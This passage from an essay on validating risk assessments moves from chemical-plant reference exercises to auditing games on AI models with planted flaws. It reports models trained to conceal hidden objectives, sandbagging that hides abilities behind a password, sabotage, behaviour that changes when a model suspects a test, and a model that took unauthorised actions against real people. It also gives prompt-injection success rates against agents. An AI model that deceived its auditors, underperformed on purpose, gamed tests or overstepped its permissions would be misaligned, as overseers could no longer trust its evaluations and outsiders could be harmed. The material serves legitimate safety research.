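The hydrogen exercise had looser rules. Ham and colleagues let nine partners from seven countries choose their own approach, and the results took such different forms that they were hard to compare. Two groups used a risk matrix, a grid that combines likelihood with severity and colours the acceptable combinations green and the worst ones red. One put more than 20 accidents in the red area, and the other put all of its accidents in the green. They had divided the axes differently, so the colours made their disagreement about the station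 look larger than it was.

The organisers then specified four leaks precisely, including the size and direction of the hole. For a leak inside the compressor building, most of the intermediate results, such as how fast the hydrogen would escape, differed by no more than about a factor of two. But estimates of the peak explosion pressure ranged from 0.2 to 12 bar, probably because the partners made different assumptions about when the walls would give way. The reference case narrowed a general disagreement to a single assumption that engineers can investigate, which is one of the more useful things such a case can do.

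BEQUAR comes closest to the position of a regulator judging a company's own risk analysis. Most of its participants represented safety authorities in countries that had recently joined the European Union or hoped to. All of them reviewed the same analysis of a plant handling sulphur dioxide and ethanol. Fabbri and colleagues found that the reviewers differed at least as much as analysts had in earlier exercises, even though those analysts had started from scratch. For the worst accident, the rupture of a sulphur dioxide tank wagon, the reviewers generally wanted a frequency about 100 times higher than the analysis gave. The consultant who had supplied the original data replied that some of the reviewers' figures were unrealistic and probably unsupported by existing data.

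The reviewers paid little attention to the assumption that staff would respond to a leak within 20 minutes, although later calculations showed that the result was much more sensitive to that assumption than to the numbers they had debated. The exercise therefore exposed a gap in how the reviewers worked, without anyone having to know the plant's true risk. The organisers could not measure how many mistakes the reviewers caught, because they had altered the analysis to disguise the plant and had no list of deliberate errors to score against. The AI risk-modelling study that falsified three of the twelve estimates it sent to an expert did have such a list.

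### Agreement without accuracy

In principle, comparing different teams' answers can disprove a claim of accuracy but cannot confirm one. If teams give very different answers to the same question, most of the answers must be wrong. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) use this argument against quantitative risk analysis in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*. They cite differences of up to a millionfold in European exercises and conclude that the technique is not accurate enough to support the decisions people base on its totals.

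This conclusion applies to risk analysis as practised in those exercises, where teams could choose their methods. The Dutch results suggest that analysts who share detailed rules disagree much less, so the argument from disagreement is weaker against them, though their accuracy is still unknown.

Measurements sometimes reveal an error that many models share. In slides from an international comparison, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2022) checked gas-dispersion models against measured concentrations. In one group of models, some predictions agreed well with the data, but with outliers included, the predictions differed by a factor of 10 to 100. Most models in the group also tended to predict too little gas far from the release in at least some of the tests. Comparing the models only with one another would have revealed the outliers but not this shared error.

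The main defence of reference cases is that predictions of very rare accidents can seldom be checked against real ones. Rae and colleagues point out that if an analysis predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that it is right. Even if the true rate were one in a thousand years, the plant would have a 96% chance of going forty years without an accident. A proper trial would require many copies of the same project, and perhaps decades of operation.

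This defence is strong for meltdowns and large explosions, but weaker for the parts of a risk estimate that researchers can check separately, such as how often a valve fails or how a gas cloud spreads. Many AI faults, including wrong answers and successful attacks on a model's safeguards, are also common enough to count, and for those an invented case is a poor substitute for testing a real model. For rare catastrophic failures, however, AI assessors are in much the same position as chemical engineers.

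Rae and colleagues propose checking how analysts carried out a risk analysis, since they cannot check its results directly. They grade an analysis by its most serious flaws. For example, if the analysts leave out what software or human error could contribute to an accident, and the stated scope doesn't exclude it, the analysis counts as invalid however precise its numbers are. Rae and colleagues call their grading scheme a hypothesis that still needs evaluation.

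No industry seems to have a habit of validation that others could copy. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 articles published in the journal *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019. It found no relationship between how often articles considered validation and their industry, country of origin or type of model.

### Hazard analyses of AI systems

AI researchers have borrowed hazard-analysis methods from older industries and tried them on example systems. The value of such a trial depends on who wrote the case, whether the method's authors also applied it, and whether anyone tried a rival method on the same case.

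HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) is a method borrowed from the chemical industry. A team of experts goes through a system part by part and combines each function with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to think of ways the function could go wrong. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP for systems that contain machine learning by adding a level for how developers build the model and another for the model's internal layers.

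They tried the method on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and parks itself. At the level of the whole vehicle, combining "no" with "action" led them to a hazard in which the vehicle drifts off course because its sensor sends no data. At the level of model development, they identified mislabelled training data and deliberate data poisoning as possible causes of failure.

Qi and colleagues compare their method with ordinary HAZOP and argue that an analysis of the vehicle alone would miss problems in how developers built the model. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the new method because they designed its extra levels, reduced the example to the vehicle's perception system, and did the analysis themselves. They also added "labeling" as an item for analysts to examine and, unsurprisingly, found labelling errors. The trial shows that the method can be used and that ordinary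 HAZOP has a gap, but not how many hazards the new method would miss or whether a second team would find the same ones.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, worked with real applications instead of invented ones. They used System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts by identifying what people could lose. Analysts then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. Finally, they identify which control actions would be dangerous, for instance because they come too late or not at all, and what could cause them.

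Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a Dutch system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that adjusts insulin doses, and the text-to-image tools that some artists use for storyboards. The depth of their information varied. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the sepsis system, the analysis relied mainly on a published paper, after a preliminary meeting with the developers. The image tools case did not focus on any one company's product, and the lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

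Using real systems makes it harder for a method's creators to leave out, even unintentionally, hazards that the method would miss. But Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the developers, and they did the analysis themselves, so some of the problem remains. They asked how to adapt STPA to AI and what it offers an analyst. The study is good evidence on both questions, and it led them to write a guideline for other analysts. To find out whether STPA detects more real hazards than HAZOP, an independent team would need to try both on the same systems, preferably ones with problems that the developers had already confirmed.

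Researchers can also write a safety case for a hypothetical model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The exercise shows what a company would have to establish. For example, an argument that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon depends on testers having brought out everything the model can do. The exercise may also expose a missing step before a company relies on the argument. But whoever writes a hypothetical safety case also invents the evidence, and can make every test result support the argument. Srivastava's refund agent has a similar limitation. A harder test would be to give reviewers a safety case in which someone else had hidden known errors, and count how many they found.

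The chemical exercises suggest how to make an invented AI system a more demanding test. Someone who had not developed the method would write the description, ideally by disguising a real product whose faults the company had already confirmed. Several teams would assess it without knowing those faults. Some would use the same method, and at least one would use two methods, as in the plan for the SAFETI runs. The organisers would leave gaps in the description at first, as a company might, and fill them in later to see how much of the teams' disagreement disappeared. Government institutes already run joint tests in which several teams examine the same real model, but a written case could also cover the staff, tools and procedures around it. Each team could be scored against the confirmed faults, whereas ASSURANCE had no correct answer to score against.

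## Trials on models with planted flaws

Researchers can score an assessment method against a known answer by planting the flaw themselves. They train a particular flaw into an open-weight model, then ask auditors who know nothing about the flaw to find it. AI researchers call the flawed model a model organism, a term from biology, where scientists breed mice and flies with known defects. When one team prepares the models and another looks for the flaws, the exercise is called an auditing game.

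The team that prepares the models, usually called the red team, chooses a flaw and trains it into a model, for example with thousands of conversations in which an assistant shows the flaw. It confirms that the flaw is present by testing the model in situations that should bring it out and comparing the results with those of the original model. It then gives the model to the auditors, or blue team, without saying what the flaw is. The auditors investigate for a limited time and submit an answer, which a referee compares with the red team's record.

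The confirmation step matters because, if the training failed to produce the flaw, an auditor's correct report that nothing is wrong will be counted as a miss.

### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) proposed auditing games as a way to validate audits. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human raters. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and the red team trained a model to exploit those mistakes and to conceal that this was its objective. Four teams of people investigated the model blind, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

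This showed that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but not how often they would. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so even a precise rate would apply to only one flaw. The teams could not repeat the test because they now knew the answer.

AI agents can repeat a game because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, reports that a single agent, taking the place of a human team, solved the game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They acknowledge that these figures may be unrepresentative because they had also used this game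 to develop the agents.

The most useful tools were those that read the model's internals and one that searched its training data, but an assessor with black-box access could not use any of them.

Success in such a game also depends on what counts as an answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on to make a model describe what it had learned from further training. They tested it on a replica of the hidden-objective model that had 52 separate biases. When the model was asked 100 general questions, its answers revealed 16 of the biases with the add-on and 2 without it, but never the objective behind them all. The add-on did well by the number of biases found, but it would have failed the original game, which required identifying the objective.

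### Fifty-six flawed models

AuditBench extends the idea to many flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours include slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and inventing citations about AI safety. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked, using two methods, one more effective than the other. The combinations make 56 models.

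To confirm the flaws, the team put each model through 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour. Every model showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, but this is a fairly weak test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter one, which required a model to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. Only 7 of the 13 models tested passed. These were smaller versions built on a different base model, Qwen3 14B, so the result does not show that flaws are missing from the Llama models behind AuditBench's main scores. It does suggest that auditors may miss some flaws in such models because the flaws are weak rather than because the auditing is poor.

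The auditor in AuditBench is an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model it is auditing, and in most trials it has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), it must submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judges whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 runs per set.

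| What the agent could use | Runs in which at least one of ten guesses was right |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion (the model continues many unfinished passages) | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling (the model writes the user's messages instead of the assistant's) | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling (the tool writes the start of the model's answer) | 51.6% |
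| Chat and one of these three techniques, without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of conversations held by Petri, an open-source auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

With so many runs, chance has little effect on the averages for these 56 models. But 14 behaviours are a small sample of what can go wrong with an AI system, and more runs would not change that. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so those 12 were not a fresh test.

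Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones raises the scores, so the 58.0% is an upper limit on how often the agent's first guess was right. A company that received such a report would have ten possible flaws to investigate, and 42% of the time none of them would be the planted one. Some of the other guesses might describe real faults, since the original Llama has quirks of its own, but the benchmark has no record of those.

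The scores would mean very little if the agent knew the list of behaviours, because it could name 10 of the 14 at random and be right 71% of the time without sending the model a message. The agent does not get the list, but AuditBench is public, so newer AI models may have learned about it in training. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) addressed this problem by using an auditor whose training data predates the benchmark.

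The score of the best tool, automated text completion, depended heavily on how the team planted the flaw. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but the overall average implies only about 31% on models that had learned it from conversations. This is probably because the tool works by having a model continue text, as the first group had been trained to do. A trial that used only models trained on documents would have made the tool look far better than it is. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against admissions, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone.

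Five of the tools read or alter the model's internals. They include sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into components that people can label, and activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest group of models, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations but had the weaker training against admissions, they made almost no difference. On models with the more effective training against admissions, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

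This is some evidence against Casper and colleagues' view that white-box access makes audits better. But it comes from one AI agent using five particular tools, and similar tools were among the most useful in the hidden-objective game. Sheshadri and colleagues also found individual cases in which the tools helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders. However, that model was one of the 12 used for tuning, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with either of two automated prompting tools.

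### Good tools that do not help

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools separately from the agent, for instance by checking whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to raise the agent's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

This is partly because the agent never tried the plain text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Automation helped because it sent a varied batch of prompts without relying on the agent to write them.

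Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Models that had been pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model writes the expected test answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. Sparse autoencoders picked out components related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

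A trial of a tool on its own can therefore overstate how much the tool would improve an audit. Tools might also rank differently for human auditors, since Anthropic's researchers note that agents sometimes struggle in ways people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation.

Comparisons between tools are safest within a single set of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report that their add-on reached 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the best earlier tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, and against that figure the improvement would look negligible. All these scores are for planted flaws, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether such gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

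### The sandbagging game

All the models in AuditBench are flawed, so its main score cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that did include sound models. The red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, or hid their abilities, on certain tests. The blue team had to identify those models and tests.

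The rules made the ground truth reliable. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the red team supplied a secret password, which proved that the model still had the ability it was hiding. A sound model could not score more than 5 points below the model it came from on any test in the game, because a larger drop might have meant that it was deliberately underperforming. The referee also read samples of the sound models' answers and excluded any model that showed signs of sandbagging. The red team could still give its models odd but harmless habits.

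The blue team had three or four people. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts, and use probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's activations. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. They could compare each suspect model with a small model they knew to be sound, but not with the other suspect models, because an assessor in a real test might have only one model to examine.

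The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, the team had to give every sandbagger at least 90% and every sound model at most 50%, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

| Model | What it was | First phase | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
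| Baobab | Sound, but overuses double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Sound; a copy of the comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. It may have overstated its confidence, since the rules required high confidence figures to win.

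The blue team's most instructive mistake was interpreting Yew's ordinary weaknesses as concealment. Yew was the same model that the team was using as its trusted comparison, with extra layers that did nothing. The team misread it because they expected the suspect models to be more capable than the comparison model.

The most useful technique in the second phase was to train a model on one correct solution to a test question and see whether its score jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed its sandbagging. But Baobab also gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. A sound model can improve if it was not doing its best before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging, since improving a sound model does no harm, but are more cautious about using it for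 detection.

The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did this training after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which they believe would have been enough to identify it. They add that success after the answers are known is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

Researchers have since tried new methods on the same models. The add-on from Shenoy and colleagues described sandbagging in 33.0% of answers for the two sandbaggers and 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the three sound models that had misled the human auditors, because the add-on works only on variants of the model it was trained for and those three came from other models.

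### Why trials need sound models

The sound models in the sandbagging game were decoys, and the number of false alarms depended on how misleading they were. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team accused none of the three sound models. In the final game, where the red team was trying to mislead it, the blue team accused all three. Decoys without odd habits would have made the same kinds of methods look much more reliable. But a red team that chooses habits to confuse auditors may cause more false alarms than ordinary models would.

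Taylor and colleagues point out that the red team in the hidden-objective game did not make any models without a hidden objective. The three successful teams were right about the model they had, but nobody knows whether they would also have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none.

Taylor and colleagues decline to give a general detection rate for their game. They had ten models, counting the practice game, and a single blue team that could not play again once it knew the answers. In the first phase of the final game, the team caught one of two sandbaggers, which is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from 1% to 99%. It also wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, which is consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. More models would narrow these ranges, but the rates would still be measured on flaws and decoys that one red team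 had designed to be difficult.

Matched controls make it easier to tell whether a method responds to the flaw or to something else about the training. Kane and colleagues made five flawed models and gave each a twin, trained on the same users' questions but always with good answers. Ten standard attacks drew admissions from the flawed models and their twins at indistinguishable rates. The researchers then trained all ten models further on open examples of the bad behaviour, allowing only 5% of the parameters to change. In every pair, the flawed model learned the behaviour faster. However, the researchers knew which models were flawed, and they say they have not established how often the method would miss a flaw or raise a false alarm.

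Prasanna and colleagues audit a suspect model indirectly, by training an ordinary model on its outputs and questioning that one instead. The new model seems to learn the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Under the most direct of three prompts, the original AuditBench models admitted their behaviour in 22% of answers on average. The models trained on their outputs did so in 65%, each measured at the point in training when it admitted its behaviour most often. The wording of a question can also produce false alarms.

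Prasanna and colleagues then repeated the procedure with a model without planted flaws as the source. False admissions never exceeded 1.5% of answers for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They reached 16.5% for the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment.

Prasanna and colleagues attribute these two exceptions mostly to the prompt. When pressed to name a goal, the ordinary model often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. Before it was trained on another model's outputs, it gave such answers 9% of the time for emotional attachment and 6.5% of the time for self-promotion.

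The judge in that check looked for one named behaviour at a time. In a separate test, Prasanna and colleagues showed three answers to an AI auditor. The auditor was not told which behaviour to look for and could conclude that there was none. Under the most direct prompt, it identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of trials on the models trained on outputs, compared with 38% on the original AuditBench models. AuditBench's own agent is not told the behaviour either, but it must submit ten guesses and cannot conclude that a model has no planted behaviour.

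Two trials at Anthropic included models without the planted flaw. One tested an agent that writes behavioural tests on request, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing its models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse either of the two models without the flaw.

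The sabotage trial is unusually relevant because it tested a procedure that a company uses. But Anthropic was testing its own method, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing. The sample was also small. Catching three out of three is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms in two cases is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 84%.

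Trials on larger numbers of models can give usable rates for both missed flaws and false alarms. Some companies let customers train their own version of a model, and an attacker can use this service to remove the model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that inspects the customer's training data and the resulting model. The agent caught about 50% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%.

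If one training job in a thousand were an attack, then among 100,000 jobs this agent would catch 50 attacks, miss 50, and raise 999 false alarms. A company using it could investigate the 1,049 flagged jobs and learn which were false alarms, but it would not know about the 50 attacks the agent missed. Researchers can count the misses in a trial because they planted the attacks themselves.

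## Whether results on stand-in models carry over

A trial on open models with planted flaws measures how well a method finds those flaws in those models. Companies and regulators need to know how well the method would find an unplanned flaw in a proprietary model. That model may differ from the open ones in training, size and surrounding safeguards, and it may also detect that it is being tested.

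### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model further on material about that flaw and little else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this training leaves traces in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. They fed 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to each of 33 altered models and to its original. For the first five tokens of each passage, they subtracted the original's activations from the altered model's and averaged the differences. They then translated these averages into words, and added them to the altered model's activations to see how its writing changed.

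One model had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. The words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent given readings like these identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them, and for 82% with no exchanges. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with up to 50 exchanges.

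Ordinary chat training, which covers a broad mix of subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues think narrow training is easy to detect because its examples all share a theme, which the model learns to represent all the time. A flaw that arose during a company's broad training would probably leave a much fainter trace, so a method that relies on such traces would do worse on it than these figures suggest.

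Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces. When that text made up half of the data, the agents generally failed to identify the subject, but some models also learned the planted facts less well.

### The same flaw, planted in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the technique used to plant a flaw matters when the flaw stays the same. They made 61 models from two small open models with about a billion parameters each. Each of the 61 had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

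The seven planting techniques included demonstrations, invented documents, and pairs of answers that teach a model to prefer the one showing the quirk. The most realistic technique added the quirk to the data for one stage of a model's original training, which was possible only because the developer had published that data.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in detection would then reflect how they had planted the quirk rather than how strong it was. Results from the four white-box methods they tried varied widely. Which planting techniques made quirks easiest or hardest to detect depended on the quirk, the underlying model and the detection method, although the most realistic technique usually produced some of the hardest cases. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order barely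 changed the scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the variation.

They then trained new models on the outputs of the first ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these new models, compared with 41.1% on models with a directly planted quirk of the same strength. This may be because the new models learned from ordinary-looking answers instead of stylistically odd training data. An assessor who had measured the method's sensitivity only on directly planted quirks would have overestimated its sensitivity on the new models by a factor of 2.5.

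The best results also depended on comparing the altered model with its original. Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have no natural counterpart to compare with, and even where the company has an earlier version, outsiders may not get access to it.

### Making model organisms more natural

Planting a flaw in a model can make it worse in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, reports that released model organisms often follow instructions less well than the models they came from. Some also repeat their training material unprompted. Of 18,584 answers from a set of smaller AuditBench models, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from the documents used to plant the flaws.

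One of AuditBench's developers replied that these models had played little part in its results. Another reader found most of the evidence of damage weak, but agreed that the flaws were too conspicuous for a demanding test of auditing. Independent researchers added that a tool designed to find such leaks had averaged a 73% detection rate on AuditBench. The tool would probably do worse on a commercial model that became deceptive on its own, because that model would have no such documents to leak.

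Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a realistic model organism. It should show the planted behaviour in the right circumstances and not otherwise. It should match the original model's knowledge and conversational ability. Its reasoning and activations on unrelated questions should also resemble the original's. To check the reasoning, for example, they have a judge model try to tell the two models' solutions to maths problems apart, and a score near 50% means the judge does no better than chance.

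Their first piece of training advice is to use pairs of answers instead of demonstrations, because this does less damage. They also suggest blending the trained model back towards the original by averaging the weights:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A test of this method used a model with a planted bias about patients' age. At q = 0.8, the model showed the bias as often as before. As q fell, its accuracy on medical questions rose from 0.82 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 matches the original model. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to use.

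Researchers disagree about mixing in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against adding general chat data by default, because it made a model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original's in all six comparisons. However, their models had almost no readable traces to remove. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect. In their eight comparisons, mixing made the quirk harder to detect in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four.

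A more natural model can be easier to audit. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent audit 163 models with planted medical biases. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that damage to a model's abilities can make a flaw either harder or easier to find.

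Models that withhold knowledge need further checks. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if a few prompts can make a model reveal what it is hiding, an elicitation method's success mostly shows that the model was an easy case. The method's failure is equally uninformative if training erased the knowledge.

### The case for continuing to use them

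The researchers who documented these problems still want to use model organisms. Minder and colleagues are optimistic about using them as tests, particularly if researchers design harder and more realistic ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many ways, including some trained on another model's outputs. Finke and colleagues point out that naturally occurring examples of withheld knowledge are scarce.

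Testing a method on models whose flaws were planted in many unrelated ways may answer part of the objection about realism, because the method's success is then less likely to depend on the side effects of any one technique. The essay *lessons from building a model organism testbed* makes this argument, and adds that a collection of models with known flaws gives researchers a concrete score to improve.

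Some model organisms need not be realistic. Another essay, *three types of model organism*, describes "worst-case" models, including those in AuditBench, which researchers make as difficult as they can in the hope that any method that works on them will also work on real models. A reader objected that hoping for this is poor security practice. The author replied that researchers need good reasons to believe that the planted case is harder than the real one. The evidence on narrow training makes that belief harder to justify, because when a model is trained to deny its flaw, the flaw may be hard to find by questioning the model but unusually easy to find by examining its internals.

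A method's failures on model organisms carry over better than its successes. If a method misses a strong flaw that left obvious traces, there is little reason to trust it with a subtle one, unless the training damaged the model in a way that hid the flaw. A success mainly justifies testing the method on harder cases. Anthropic reports that methods developed in its hidden-objective game informed later audits of its production models. This shows that the company found the methods useful, but not how many flaws they missed.

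### Open-weight and proprietary models

Results from a stand-in model with a realistic planted flaw may still not carry over if the stand-in differs from the commercial model in other ways. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Proprietary models violated medical ethics in a median of 23.7% of responses, compared with 72.8% for open-weight models.

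Part of this gap may come from the choice of models. The open-weight models ranged from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, and among them, size and release date were the main determinants of safety. A large, recent open model may therefore be a much better stand-in than the median suggests. The study also accessed the proprietary models through their companies' interfaces but ran most open ones locally, so it cannot fully separate the effect of training from that of any filters the companies applied.

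The gap matters for validation because frequent failures are easy to find. A model that failed at random on 72.8% of requests would have a 98% chance of failing at least once in three requests. A test that works well on such a model may include far too few requests to detect a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied one red-teaming method to agents built on open-weight and proprietary models. The agents worked in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal, and programs checked whether each attack had caused the intended harm, such as moving money. When the user asked for the harm directly, the highest attack success rate was 59.6%, against an agent running on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When an outsider hid the instructions in the agent's data or tools, the highest rate was 55.7%, against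 Google's agent software. Proprietary systems were therefore not safer against every kind of attack.

Because the programs check the outcome, a recorded success is good evidence of a real weakness. But these rates measure only how often the attacks worked, not how many weaknesses the red-teaming missed, so the method's sensitivity is unknown for both kinds of model. Chen and colleagues also refined their attacks against a stand-in agent, so the results for other agents depend partly on how well those attacks transfer.

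To measure that difference, researchers would have to plant the same flaw in an open model and a proprietary one, then audit both in the same way. Anthropic has done part of this by rebuilding its hidden-objective model on Llama 3.3 70B and releasing the copy. Combining the results of existing safety tests would not work instead, because companies use different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently across frontier models.

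### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It undermines an assessment if the model then behaves differently than it would in real use. The latest models suspect tests very often. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

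The 96% figure does not show how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model that also suspected a test in most ordinary conversations might behave the same way in tests and in real use. To interpret the figure, an assessor would need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use.

A model's written reasoning may not show that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from a policy institute, cites AISI tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An assessor who discarded only the transcripts in which the model mentioned a test would keep most of those in which it had recognized one.

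Anthropic also looks in a model's internals for awareness that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's report on Mythos 5.2. A judge model classified awareness of a test as having shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the audit's results for the effect of awareness.

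Results may not carry over even between successive versions of a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but for Fable 5.1 the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative and used the line most likely to show an effect. Even so, a method validated on Fable 5.1 could have seemed unaffected by such cues and then understated Fable 5.2's misbehaviour almost fivefold.

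If a model suspects it is being tested, its bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking test with internet access on Claude Mythos 5, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test.

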